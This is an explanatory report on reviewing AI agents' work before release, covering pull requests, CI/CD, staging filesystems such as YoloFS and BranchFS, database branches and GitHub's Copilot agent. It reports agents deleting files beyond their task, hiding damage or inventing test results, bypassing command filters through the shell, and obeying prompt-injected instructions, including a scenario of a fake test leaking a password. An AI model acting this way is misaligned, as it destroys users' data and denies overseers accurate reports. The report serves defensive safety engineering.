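# Reviewing AI agents' work before release: drafts, sandboxes, promotion and rollback

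## Background: from an agent's draft to a live change

Review before release means keeping work out of live use until someone has inspected and approved it. Software teams have done this for decades, with one person writing a change and another checking it. AI agents increasingly do the writing, and they now produce database changes, documents and web pages as well as code.

An AI agent is a language model joined to a program that gives it tools. The model acts only by outputting requests, such as to open a file or run a command. The program carries out each request and returns the result to the model as text, and this repeats until the model reports that it has finished. What an agent can change therefore depends on its tools. With a file editor it can rewrite a shop's code, with a password to the shop's database it can alter customers' orders, and with access to the mail system it can email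 every customer in a few seconds.

An agent's artifacts are the lasting things it produces or alters. An artifact can exist for a while as a staged change, which is recorded and can be inspected but has not yet altered the live system. Reviewing an agent's work before release depends on this interval.

### One request, four artifacts

Suppose an online shop gives customers 30 days to return what they bought, and the owner asks an agent to shorten the period to 14. The period sits in the shop's code as a single number. When a customer asks to return something, the program adds that number to the date of the order and refuses if the resulting date has passed. So the obvious change is one line long. A diff, which is a display of what a change would add, alter or remove relative to the current version, would show it like this:

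```diff
- RETURN_PERIOD_DAYS = 30
+ RETURN_PERIOD_DAYS = 14
```

The owner asked for exactly this change, but on its own it would apply the new number to every order, including those placed when the shop promised 30 days. A customer who bought a coat three weeks ago would suddenly lose the right to return it. The agent therefore also has to write a database migration, a script that changes the structure or contents of a database. This one adds a column for each order's return deadline to the table of orders and sets it to 30 days for existing orders. The code then gives each new order a deadline of 14 days and checks the column when a return comes in. Telling customers about the change requires two more artifacts, a new help page and an email.

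The agent does this work in a sandbox, an environment that limits what its actions can reach. The shop keeps its code in a repository, where Git, the most common version-control system, stores the files and their earlier versions. The agent starts a branch, a separate line of work that doesn't change the main version, and saves its progress there in commits. A Git commit is a recorded version of the files. This is easy to confuse with the more general sense of "commit", which is to make a staged change part of the real state. Git commits on the agent's branch don't affect what customers see.

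When the code and the migration script are ready, the agent opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge its branch into the main one. The pull request's page shows the diff, the discussion and the results of automated checks. Opening the pull request starts continuous integration (the CI in CI/CD), in which a server builds the program with the change included and runs the tests. One useful test would create an order dated 20 days before the change and confirm that the shop still accepts its return. If the test fails, the pull request cannot be merged. A gate is a point that a change can pass only after meeting a stated condition, such as passing a test. A colleague's approval can also be a gate.

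Merging adds the change to the main branch, but customers don't see it yet. Continuous delivery, the other half of CI/CD, then packages the merged code and installs it in a test environment. This is a copy of the shop with invented orders, where someone can try to return a coat. Moving the package from the test environment to the production environment, which is the real shop, is called promotion. The term also covers publishing the draft help page.

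A change can be installed in production before it is released, that is, before it begins to affect users. Teams often wrap new behaviour in a feature flag, a switch inside the running program, so the 14-day rule could sit in production, switched off, until the first of the month. Teams commonly do this with agents' work too. Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) describes a two-week sprint in August at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Claude opened the pull requests and engineers approved each one. The engineers kept risky changes behind flags, nearly 200 of them over the two weeks, and released the riskiest to employees before customers. Anthropic says that none of the more than 3,000 changes led to a customer-facing incident or a rollback.

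A rollback returns a live system to an earlier version. In code, a revert does this by adding a new change that cancels the old one. The four parts of the returns change differ a good deal on this point:

| Artifact | Staged form | What makes it live | If it turns out to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Branch with an open pull request | Merging, deploying, switching on the flag | Switch off the flag or revert |
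| Database migration | Script, plus its result on a test copy | Running it on the production database | Write a further script or restore a backup |
| Help page | Unpublished draft | Publishing | Put the earlier version back |
| Email | Draft text and list of recipients | Sending | Send a correction |

Nobody can unsend the email. A correction is a compensation, a new action that offsets an effect without erasing it.

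The parts also depend on one another. The new column has to exist before the code that reads it goes live, and the email should not go out until the shop is sure of the rest. Even if each of the four parts is sensibly approved on its own, the owner could send the email on Monday and an engineer could roll back the code on Tuesday, leaving customers with an email that promises 14 days when the shop allows 30.

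### Approving a plan, an action or a result

An agent may ask a person for three different kinds of approval. It may present a plan before starting, for example to add a deadline column, fill it in for existing orders, change the rule for new ones, rewrite the help page and draft an email. It may stop partway through to ask permission for a single action, such as running a particular command on the database. Or it may hand over a finished result.

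Suppose the agent's migration script mistakenly sets a deadline of 14 days for existing orders instead of 30. A reviewer can't catch this from the plan, because "fill in the deadline for existing orders" describes both the correct script and the faulty one. A request for permission to run the migration doesn't help either, since the reviewer sees only the command's name, not what it will do to the table. The mistake becomes clear when someone runs the script on a test copy and sees that an order from three weeks ago has a deadline that has already passed.

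This report covers review of results, which cannot replace review of the plan or permission for single actions. It comes last, so if the owner meant 14 working days, the agent has already built four artifacts on a misreading that a glance at the plan would have caught. It also takes the reader the most effort. And it cannot prevent harm the agent does while producing the result, such as deleting a live table while exploring the database. Permission for single actions is meant to prevent such harm, but people who get these requests all day tend to start approving them by reflex. A sandbox that keeps the live table out of reach may work better.

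In practice teams mix all three. Andrea Griffiths, a developer advocate at the code-hosting company GitHub, combines them in the company's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them*. She advises reviewers to ask for an implementation plan before spending time on a large pull request from an agent. She wants a person to give approval between analysis and execution in any automated workflow that touches production. When the diff is finished, she tells reviewers to trace the most important path through the code from input to output and check the boundary cases. In the returns example, that path runs from an order's date to the shop's decision, and the boundary case to try is an order placed the day before the change.

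### Pipelines, pull requests and agents

Most of these tools predate AI agents by 15 years or more. Linus Torvalds created Git in 2005 for the Linux kernel. *Rethinking Version Control for an Agentic World*, on pepicrft.me, recounts that the kernel's developers worked far apart and merged their changes periodically. Contributors to such a project need a way to ask a maintainer to merge a branch. GitHub, which opened in 2008, gave this request, called a pull request, a web page and a button. Pull requests gradually became the normal place for programmers to read each other's code.

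*Continuous Delivery* (Humble and Farley, 2010) sets out the deployment pipeline, a route from merged code to running software. Martin Fowler, whose book series includes it, recalls visiting a project at a Swiss insurance company in the late 1990s that put its software into production every night. This was unusual, and some of the organisations that Humble, Farley and their colleagues later worked with had struggled to deploy once a year. Continuous integration had helped programmers keep their work compatible, but customers don't benefit from merged code until it is deployed. Fowler presents the book as an account of this "last mile" between the main branch and production.

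The chapter on pipelines in InformIT's *Continuous Delivery* extract describes projects where testers waited for a usable build (a packaged version of the software) and programmers received bug reports weeks after they had moved on. Teams found out near the end of a project that the design could not meet requirements such as speed or capacity. The chapter's remedy is to automate the whole path to release and make each version's position on it visible. Every change produces a build, which then goes through commit tests, automated acceptance tests, capacity tests, integration tests and manual tests, according to Graham King's notes on the book. Testers press a button to install a build in a test environment, and operations staff use the same mechanism for production, so the team has rehearsed the deployment many times by release day.

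The pipeline separates the decision to promote a build from the work of installing it, which matters for agents' work because a person can make the decision while machines do the installing. It also matters that the book covered more than code. Humble's post announcing it, *Continuous Delivery* (2010), listed the automation of data migration and even governance among its topics, so the shop's new column belongs in the pipeline as much as its new rule does.

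Agents began submitting work through this system in 2025. Earlier coding assistants had mostly suggested lines inside a programmer's editor, and the programmer accepted or rejected each suggestion while typing. In May 2025 OpenAI launched its Codex agent and GitHub launched a coding agent under its Copilot brand. Both take a task, work on it in their own cloud environment and deliver the result as a pull request, which Copilot opens as a draft. Teams could therefore put an agent's work through the tests and approvals they already had, but they had set the capacity of those checks to match the speed at which people write code.

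### How many changes there are to review

Anthropic, which makes AI agents, merged an average of about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day as of September, according to its engineering post on redesigning its source control (Anthropic, 2026). The count covers its monorepo, the single repository that holds most of a company's code. The company says that writing code no longer limits its output and that the strain has moved to the systems that store, build and test the code. Over five months, it replaced Git in the monorepo with its own system, Scion.

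The September figure may overstate the increase. Anthropic published a chart of daily merges with the post. Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, describes it as showing about 17,000 changes a day in early September, with a peak of 30,401 on 9 September. If his description is right, the company compared an average for May with something close to its best day in September. The like-for-like rise over the four months would still be large, but nearer sevenfold than twelvefold.

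Griffiths's routine for checking an agent's pull request takes ten minutes. Reviewing 2,500 changes a day this way would take about 417 hours, or the full eight-hour workday of some 52 people. At 17,000 changes a day it would take about 354 people, and at 30,000 it would take 625.

Few organisations are in this position yet. GitLab's *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (2026) reports that over the past year customers of its hosting service created 40% more CI/CD pipelines and pushed code 50% more often. GitLab sells infrastructure for agents, so it has no reason to understate this growth. The comparison is loose because pushes and pipelines are not merges, but a 50% increase in a year poses a very different problem from a sevenfold increase in four months. Anthropic also has unusually free access to its own models. Its figures are therefore better evidence of what can happen to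 a review process than of what is typical.

Second Thoughts' *Anthropic's Scion* quotes an Anthropic post in which the seven-person team behind Scion says it still reviews every change to the system, but now examines the intent of a change and no longer reads every line. This is a real check, and it may be a good one for a team that knows its system well, but it makes approving a result more like approving a plan. Such a review could miss the error in the shop's migration, where the intent was fine but a number was wrong.

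Another Anthropic team, which makes the coding agent Claude Code and keeps its code outside the monorepo, divides the work differently. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, a post written with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, Wang (2026) says that Claude has reviewed and fixed most changes at least once before anyone asks a person to look. On each pull request, automated tests and two AI reviews (one of them for security) can block the merge, and a classifier determines whether the change needs approval from zero, one or two people. After the merge, employees get the new version first and the public gets it gradually. This sequence resembles the one Humble and Farley describe, except that some changes now reach customers without a second person having read them.

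## Keeping an agent's changes separate until they are accepted

In the returns example, the agent's Git branch kept the new code away from customers, and a test copy of the database did the same for the migration. But an agent also installs packages, runs build scripts, moves folders and edits settings, often on a programmer's own computer, and much of this never shows up in a pull request.

A sandbox reduces the risk by limiting what the agent's actions can reach. Staging makes changes within those limits reversible by recording them apart from the real files or data until someone accepts them. If a sandbox lets the agent write only to the shop's project folder, a faulty command can't delete the owner's photos, but it can delete the whole project. With staging, the folder would look empty to the agent, but the original files would stay on the disk and the owner could reject the deletion.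 Staging doesn't stop the agent from reading the owner's passwords, though, because reading a file makes no change that could be undone.

A common way to stage files is an overlay filesystem. (A filesystem is the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files.) Turso's *Copy-on-Write Overlays*, the documentation of a storage product for agents, describes a read-only base layer that holds the original files and a delta layer that receives everything the agent writes. The agent sees the two layers as one ordinary folder. When it changes an original file, the overlay copies that file into the delta layer and changes the copy, a technique called copy-on-write.

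An agent's changes need to be kept separate even when a project uses Git. Git records versions and shows differences, but only for selected files inside one repository, as Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. It misses files elsewhere on the computer and any files the programmer has told it to ignore, which often include passwords and large data files. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete. In one case they cite, Claude Code ran a deletion command from the wrong directory and destroyed that folder, along with at least 76 commits that the user had not yet copied to a server.

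### What 290 reports show

That case comes from what Zhong and colleagues describe as the first systematic study of agents misusing files. They collected 290 public reports dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of software vulnerabilities. They left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, then reviewed its output and refined the definitions.

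In 158 reports the agent did harm, and in another 49 someone demonstrated a way to attack it. The remaining 83 describe a weakness without demonstrated harm. Among the 207 incidents and attacks, 44% involved overwriting or corrupting files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project folder. One agent, for example, destroyed 110 legal documents in a user's iCloud storage by copying the empty placeholders that stood in for the files and then deleting the originals.

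Where the reports made clear whether the user could recover, 40% of cases were unrecoverable (23% total losses and 17% partial), 29% took substantial effort to repair, for instance from backups, and 31% were easy to repair. The agents did not reliably report the damage. Where their reaction was known, 68% carried on as if nothing had happened, and 11% gave a false account, such as invented test results.

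These percentages describe reported failures, so they don't measure how often agents damage files. People file reports when they have lost something, and popular tools with public issue trackers get the most reports (97 concern Claude Code and 61 concern Codex). The figure of 83% for users who noticed the harm immediately is probably too high, because few people report damage they never discovered.

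The researchers traced 168 reports at least partly to the model, 218 to the harness (the program that carries out the model's requests) and 105 to the user's part in approving actions. A report could have more than one cause.

Models misread the task or went beyond it. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and the agent deleted all the project's code. Written instructions didn't reliably prevent this. In 38 reports the model ignored them, and in 28 the harness had dropped them from the model's working text when it shortened a long session. In 21 reports the model followed instructions that an attacker had planted in a file, web page or similar material, which is called prompt injection.

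The harnesses' protections often failed because they checked which tool or command the agent used instead of the effect it would have. Many harnesses have rules about which files their built-in tools may open, but in 77 reports the agent could get around such rules by using the shell, the computer's command line. Harnesses therefore also filter shell commands by their wording, but this doesn't work well either, because different commands can have the same effect. A filter that blocks `rm`, the usual command for deleting a file, doesn't stop a line of Python that deletes the same file.

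Sandboxes caused trouble in 41 reports. Some blocked legitimate work, such as running a project's tests, and the harness then offered to rerun the command outside the sandbox. Users who saw this offer repeatedly tended to switch the sandbox off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance because the user has to configure each new capability.

### Approval fatigue

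Most harnesses also ask the user to approve commands before they run. But as with the shop's migration, the prompts show the command and not its effects. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever `setup.py` contains. When Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace one word in a file, the approval prompt showed a script with several commands and error checks. Even a careful reader can struggle with such prompts. In 80 of the 290 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval.

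Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to what one is approving. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of permission prompts, though Anthropic acknowledges that this could mean most requests are harmless. A test with dangerous commands provides better evidence. Hyrax, a software vendor, reports that testers in an Anthropic study caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, so they seem to read some of what they approve.

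Anthropic published its comparison to support its August 2026 decision to make auto mode, in which a classifier checks commands in place of the user, the default on most of its plans. Hyrax reports that the classifier caught 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic had a reason to want human reviewers to do badly, and the figures here come secondhand from another vendor. Still, the decline over a session fits what the misuse reports describe. Staging offers another solution, because people don't need to approve a command in advance if they can inspect its effects and discard them.

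### How YoloFS stages a session

Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem called YoloFS to do this. Its name alludes to "YOLO mode", a nickname for letting an agent run without approval prompts. YoloFS sits between the agent's commands and the computer's real filesystem, so every attempt to read or change a file passes through it. It keeps track of the changes with three structures:

- **The staged file store** is a folder containing the contents of every file the agent has changed or created. Each file has a number in place of a name.
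- **The override tree** records where the contents of each changed path now are. A path can lead to a staged file, to an original file (possibly one that used to have a different name) or to nothing, if the agent has deleted it. YoloFS looks up all other paths on the real disk.
- **The journal** is a list of changes to the override tree, in order. YoloFS only ever adds to it.

YoloFS keeps file names separate from file contents, so it can rename a file by changing an entry in the override tree, without copying the file. OverlayFS, the overlay filesystem built into Linux, has to copy an original file into its delta layer to rename it, even if the file is very large.

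The paper works through six operations on a folder `a/` that contains three files, `x`, `y` and `z`:

| Step | What the agent does | Journal entry | Effect on the override tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empties `a/x` | Stage `a/x` as item 1 | `a/x` leads to staged file 1 |
| 2 | Writes new text to `a/x` | None | No change, as the text goes straight into staged file 1 |
| 3 | Deletes `a/y` | Delete `a/y` | `a/y` leads to nothing |
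| 4 | Renames `a/x` to `a/y` | Rename `a/x` to `a/y` | `a/y` leads to staged file 1, `a/x` to nothing |
| 5 | Creates a folder `c/` | Stage `c/` as item 2 | `c/` leads to staged folder 2 |
| 6 | Moves `a/` to `c/b/` | Rename `a/` to `c/b/` | `c/b/` leads to the original `a/`, and `a/` to nothing; the entries for `x` and `y` move too |

The agent now sees a folder `c/b/` with two files, the new `y` and the untouched `z`. On the disk, `a/` still contains all three originals. For the review, YoloFS replays the journal to work out the net changes: `a/` moved to `c/b/`, `x` deleted and `y` modified. The user doesn't have to trace how the new `y` began as a rewritten `x`.

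After the review, the user can commit the changes to disk, abort the session or leave everything staged for later. To commit, YoloFS goes through the override tree, moves `a/` to its new place, installs the staged `y` and deletes `x`. Aborting clears all three structures and leaves the disk as it was. YoloFS rejects any commit request from the agent's side, which it can recognize because it runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system.

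YoloFS also helps the agent find its mistakes as it works. By default, it takes a snapshot after each command and gives the agent a list of the files the command changed. A snapshot is only a marker in the journal. If the agent later edits a file it staged before the marker, YoloFS puts the new version in a separate staged file and keeps the old one. To return to a snapshot, YoloFS rebuilds the override tree from the journal entries that led up to it. The abandoned steps stay in the journal, so the user can still inspect them and the agent can go back to them if returning to the snapshot was a mistake.

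Reading needs different treatment, so each path has a rule that allows access, blocks it, allows only reading, or pauses the program to ask the user, either on any access or only on writes. In the paper's example, an agent builds a program containing a malicious package, which tries to read the user's SSH key (used to log in to other computers) and change a settings file. An ordinary approval prompt would show only the build command. With YoloFS, the user sees a request to read the key and refuses it. The change to the settings file remains staged. The agent sees both events and can return to the previous snapshot and try a different package.

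### How well YoloFS worked

Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 tasks to test whether agents would notice damage once they could see it. In each task, a routine command secretly did something destructive. For example, a code formatter deleted documentation, and a packaging script deleted the source code. In some tasks the agent could discover this by reading a short script, while in others the command ran a compiled program. The researchers didn't tell the agent to look for damage.

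Without YoloFS, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 failed 10 of the 11 tasks. In the other task, it examined the program first and asked the user what to do. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in 8 tasks. In one of these, it saw that a linter, a program that checks code for errors and poor style, had deleted two files. It remarked that this was unusual for a linter and went back to the previous snapshot.

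In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. One deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, which the agent took for normal deployment behaviour. An installation script overwrote the project's settings with defaults, and the agent thought the change looked safe. Such changes are harder to judge because they fit the task, and only someone who knows what the owner wants can tell that they are wrong.

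YoloFS kept these three changes staged, so a user could still have rejected them, but the experiment didn't test whether users would. The project's website still lists all 11 tasks under "Caught the damage" in *Benchmark methodology and results*. It gives Codex a score of zero, although Codex had asked the user before running the commands outside its sandbox. The paper treats the cases differently because Codex's prompt shows the command but not its effects. That distinction is fair, but YoloFS's score assumes a user review that nobody carried out.

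The projects were also tiny, with 10 to 41 lines of code, and two missing files are easy to notice in a project of that size. They might go unnoticed in the same paper's speed test, where the researchers built the Linux kernel, applied a series of patches and committed more than 100,000 files at the end. YoloFS was as fast as the ordinary filesystem in that test, apart from an extra 3.5 seconds for the commit, but no reviewer can read a list of 100,000 files. A team would need some way to set aside the files that a build generates and show the reviewer the rest.

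A second experiment measured interruptions. It used 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file:

| Setup | Tasks completed | User prompts per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved the number of prompts for Claude Code, but Codex needed equally few with its sandbox. The count excludes the review at the end of a session, where YoloFS moves much of the user's work. A program stood in for the user and approved every request, so the experiment can't show whether people answer better when they see a file's name rather than a command. The experiment also tested single operations, so it provides little evidence about sessions that last for hours, when approval fatigue should be worst.

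### Several attempts at once

YoloFS holds a session's changes until a person accepts them. Some agents try several solutions in parallel and keep only one, so they need several staged versions of the same folder. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes BranchFS, a filesystem for this purpose.

BranchFS first freezes the original folder so that nobody can write to it during the attempts. Each attempt gets a branch with its own delta layer. When the agent opens a file, BranchFS looks for it in the branch's layer, then in the layers of any parent branches, and finally in the original folder. When the agent deletes a file, BranchFS leaves a marker so that the older version doesn't reappear. Creating a branch takes about 0.3 milliseconds, whether the folder contains 100 files or 10,000.

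When the first branch commits, BranchFS applies its deletions and changed files to the parent and invalidates all the other branches, because they started from a version that is no longer current. This avoids having to merge conflicting changes. It works well if three agents each write the returns migration and the shop needs only one version. But if one agent wrote the code and another the help page in parallel branches, and the shop needed both, whichever committed first would invalidate the other's work. Wang and Zheng leave merging for future work.

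BranchFS also differs from YoloFS in who accepts the change. An agent's program can commit a branch without a person's involvement, typically once the tests pass. If the shop's tests didn't include an older order, the faulty migration with its 14-day deadline could finish first and be accepted. The library that accompanies BranchFS can instead score several candidates and commit the best one, but that choice is only as good as the scoring. Branches can also contain further branches, each of which commits only to its parent. A team could let agents compete inside a parent branch and have a person review the winner before the parent is committed.

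Wang and Zheng present BranchFS as a prototype. They also propose a new Linux function to stop programs still running in the losing attempts and keep attempts from interfering with one another, but have not built it. When Zhong and colleagues tried BranchFS on their Linux kernel test, it added over two minutes to a 20-second build, and a bug then stopped it from going further.

### Branches of a database

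The shop's orders are in a database, so staging the project's files doesn't protect them. The simplest solution is to give the agent a full copy of the database, but making one for each attempt is slow and uses a lot of storage. Several database systems now offer branches instead. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) defines a branch as a named, isolated version of a database that can change independently while sharing as much unchanged data as possible with its parent.

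Neon and Dolt apply copy-on-write in different ways. Neon, a hosted version of the PostgreSQL database, keeps a log of all changes and creates a branch by marking a point in that log. The branch and its parent share everything before that point and add separate entries after it. Dolt stores its data as a tree of small pieces, and a branch is a pointer to the top of the tree. When someone changes a row, Dolt rewrites only the pieces on the path from the top down to that row.

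Ang and colleagues give an example that closely resembles the returns migration. An agent has to sort a shop's customers into loyalty tiers:

1. It creates branch B1 from the main database and adds an empty column for the tier.
2. It creates B2 from B1 and fills in the column from customers' past payments.
3. Test queries on B2 show almost everyone in the lowest tier, so the thresholds must be wrong.
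4. It goes back to B1, creates B3 and fills in the column with new thresholds.
5. The tests pass. B3 becomes part of the main database, and the agent deletes the other branches.

In the returns example, the faulty script that gives existing orders 14 days would be in B2. Someone could query the order from three weeks ago, see that its deadline had passed, and discard B2 without losing the new column in B1.

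In *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) observed that agents at Neon created 20 times as many branches as humans and performed 50 times as many rollbacks. A rollback here means abandoning a trial, so the second figure doesn't imply that agents damaged 50 times as many live databases. The paper gives no period or sample size, so both figures are a rough indication at best.

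The systems perform poorly when agents use many branches. Ang and colleagues tested four branchable databases and two methods built into PostgreSQL on five kinds of work, and none completed all five within two hours. Neon was about 25 times slower than Dolt at creating branches, partly because it starts a separate server for each one. Dolt's reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) explains that developers create a few long-lived branches, whereas some search methods for agents need hundreds or thousands. A team that wants to inspect one migration needs only a handful, so these limits mainly affect agents that search through many alternatives.

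Of the production systems that Ang and colleagues compared, only Dolt fully supports showing the differences between two branches and merging them. On Neon, a reviewer can query the agent's branch but has to write the comparison themselves. The team can't merge the branch into the main database, so it has to run the migration script again on the production database, where customers have been placing orders since the agent made its branch. The reviewer therefore approves the script based on what it did to slightly older data.

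Code and data also have to match, since the new returns code needs the deadline column. The web development platform Replit, whose agent builds apps for its users, saves the two together. When a user previews an earlier checkpoint of an app, Replit requests a branch of the database from that exact moment, according to Neon, which supplies the databases. This may still miss some changes, because an agent's changes soon spread from database tables to the rest of the computing environment, as DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, notes. The group has released two open-source tools, StateFork and Waypoint, that can branch and restore the whole environment.

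### Emails, passwords and other effects that cannot wait

With these methods, the shop can stage most of the returns change. The new code, the migration script and the text of the help page are files, and the agent can run the migration on a branch of the database. Publishing systems often let the help page be saved as a draft, too. The owner can then inspect everything and throw away whatever is wrong.

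The agent can write the email's text and recipient list to a staged file, but sending the email has an effect outside any filesystem or database. Wang and Zheng state that BranchFS doesn't reverse network activity or other external effects when a branch aborts. YoloFS also covers only files and leaves other channels to other tools. If the agent sent the email while trying out its code, aborting the session would restore every file, but the customers would still have the email.

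This can happen by accident even when the agent works on a copy. A branch of the production database contains real customers' email addresses. If the shop's program automatically notifies customers whose return deadline has changed, running the migration and the program on the branch could email thousands of people about a change that nobody has approved. The shop can avoid this by disabling outgoing mail in the agent's sandbox or by replacing the addresses in the branch with invented ones.

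Secrets pose a similar problem. If the agent reads the password to the shop's mail system, aborting the session doesn't remove it from the text the model has already received, or take it back from an attacker who has obtained it. The owner can only change the password, which is a form of compensation. Aborting doesn't undo the exposure of customers' personal details in a database branch either, and a rule about file access won't protect them if the agent can query the tables directly.

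Such actions need a check beforehand. Someone should see the email's final text and recipients before the mail system sends it. Wang and Zheng suggest holding external actions in a buffer until the branch commits and discarding them if it aborts, though they haven't implemented this. Some systems already similarly record a request to write without carrying it out. Holding actions this way suits an email, because the agent can continue without a reply. It would be harder with a refund if the agent needed the payment company's confirmation number for its next step.

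Gates bring back the approval prompts that tire people out, so their number matters. If the owner keeps the mail password from the agent and lets it edit staged files freely, the returns job could need only one review of the code, help page and migration, then one decision on whether to send the email.

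## Draft pull requests and who may approve them

On GitHub, the review of the shop's code, help page and migration would normally happen on a pull request. A programmer can open a pull request as a draft, which GitHub won't merge until someone marks it as ready for review. GitHub's own coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, submits its work as a draft pull request. GitHub designed its approval rules for human authors, and in a few places they don't suit the agent well.

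### From an issue to a merge

Suppose the shop's owner describes the returns change in an issue (an entry in a project's list of bugs and requests) and assigns it to Copilot. The owner needs write access, which is permission to change the repository. According to GitHub's guide to using the agent, Copilot receives the issue's title, description and existing comments, along with any instructions the owner adds, but doesn't see later comments. If a colleague comments "existing orders must keep their 30 days" after the owner has assigned the issue, someone has to repeat this on the pull request for Copilot to see it.

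The agent works in a temporary environment run by GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs, where it can edit files and run the project's tests. GitHub's *Application card* explains that a firewall restricts the environment's internet connections and that GitHub destroys the environment after each session. A session can last at most 59 minutes, so the owner may have to split up a large task.

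The agent pushes its work to a new branch with a name that starts with `copilot/`. Before it finishes, it checks the new code for security flaws, passwords and vulnerable packages. It also runs Copilot code review, a separate feature that comments on pull requests, and tries to fix any problems. The security checks wouldn't catch a migration that gives existing orders 14 days, because that script has no security flaw.

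When the agent finishes, it requests a review from the owner. The owner can ask for changes by mentioning `@copilot` in a comment on the pull request. The agent then starts another session, keeps the context of the earlier ones and adds commits to the same branch. GitHub recommends submitting review comments in a batch. People can push their own commits to the branch. Once everyone is satisfied, someone marks the draft as ready, the required reviewers approve it and a person merges it.

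Copilot can also work on pull requests that people have opened. It used to put its changes in a second pull request on top of the first. GitHub's *Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull request* (2026) describes how, since March 2026, it has pushed them to the existing branch instead. This saves a step, but the agent's changes no longer have a separate diff unless the user asks for one.

GitHub's documentation sets these limits on the agent:

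| | The agent may | The agent may not |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Change any file in the task's repository | Change other repositories in the same task |
| Branches | Push to its own `copilot/` branch, or to the branch of a pull request where someone mentioned it | Push to the main branch or run Git commands such as `git push` directly |
| Secrets | Use those that someone has added for Copilot | Use the repository's or organisation's other Actions secrets |
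| Tests | Run them in its own environment | Start the repository's automated workflows, unless an administrator allows it |
| Pull request | Open one per task, describe it and add commits | Mark it as ready, approve it or merge it |

Two of these limits can surprise a team. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* warns that the agent ignores content exclusions, so it can read and change files that administrators have set Copilot to avoid. Each task also produces one pull request in one repository, so a shop that keeps its help pages in a separate repository needs two tasks for the returns change. Each pull request gets its own approval, and someone has to make sure the two go live together.

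### Where a person first sees the work

According to GitHub's guide to starting tasks, Copilot always opens a pull request immediately when a user assigns it an issue, but by default it only works on a branch when a user types a request into GitHub's agents page. The user can then read the diff and ask for corrections before opening a pull request. This suits work that may need several attempts, because colleagues don't have to look at the early ones. Copilot also opens a pull request immediately for requests sent from Slack, Jira and similar tools.

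Other coding agents have put the first check at a different point. When OpenAI launched Codex in 2025, the user saw a finished diff and could then ask for revisions, open a pull request or copy the changes to their own computer. Google's Jules, from the same year, first showed the user a plan to approve. Claude Code usually works on the programmer's computer, where the user can inspect the changed files before asking it to open a pull request. A team that uses several agents can't assume that every pull request had the same scrutiny before it was opened.

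### Why the repository's tests wait

A GitHub Actions workflow is a file of instructions that GitHub carries out after a certain event, such as a push to a pull request. The shop's tests would normally run in a workflow. By default, workflows don't run on Copilot's changes until someone with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows".

This delay protects secrets. A workflow that tests a pull request runs the code in it, and if the workflow also holds the password to the shop's test database, that code can read the password. An attacker could use prompt injection to get the agent to write a "test" that sends the password to another server. Without the delay, the attacker would have the password before a reviewer found the suspicious line. The agent could also change the workflow files themselves, so that a job that used to run only the tests does something else. GitHub's *Review output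 from Copilot* tells users to inspect the changes before pressing the button and to check the folder containing these files especially carefully.

GitHub compares the agent to an outside contributor to an open-source project. Such contributors usually work in a fork (a copy of the repository under their own account), and GitHub normally withholds secrets from workflows that run on a fork's code. Copilot's branch is in the repository itself, so this protection doesn't apply and the button matters more.

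Waiting for a person to look at the change delays the team's official checks, though the agent can still run tests in its own environment. If the owner asks for six small corrections, someone may have to press the button to start the checks after each one. A hurried reviewer could press it just to find out whether the tests pass, much as users of coding agents approve permission prompts by reflex.

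In March 2026 GitHub added a setting that lets a repository's administrators skip this step. According to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, approval protects tokens, secrets and repository permissions but "slows down the feedback loop" for checking Copilot's work, so some teams may prefer automatic runs despite the risks. Approval remains the default, and GitHub warns on its settings page that without it, unreviewed code may gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets.

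The risk depends on what the workflows can reach. If the shop's tests use invented orders and need no passwords, running them automatically exposes little. But the setting applies to the whole repository, so one workflow with a production password would make automatic runs dangerous. Before turning the setting on, the shop could move such passwords to workflows that run only after a merge.

### Why the requester's approval does not count

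Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task among people so that no one can complete it alone. In accounting, the employee who enters an invoice shouldn't also approve its payment. This makes fraud harder, because two people would have to cooperate, and it gives someone else a chance to notice an honest mistake. Software teams separate duties by requiring at least one approval on each pull request, and GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own.

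An engineer could easily use an agent to get around this requirement. Suppose the shop requires one approval and an engineer asks Copilot to make the returns change. The pull request carries Copilot's name, so if GitHub checked only the name, the engineer could approve it. The record would show an author and a separate reviewer, although only one person was involved.

GitHub therefore doesn't count the approval of the person who requested the work. According to an older version of GitHub's review instructions, the requester can still approve the pull request, but someone else must also approve it before it can be merged. Copilot sends its first review request to someone whose approval doesn't count, but this still makes sense because the owner is most likely to know whether existing orders should keep their 30 days.

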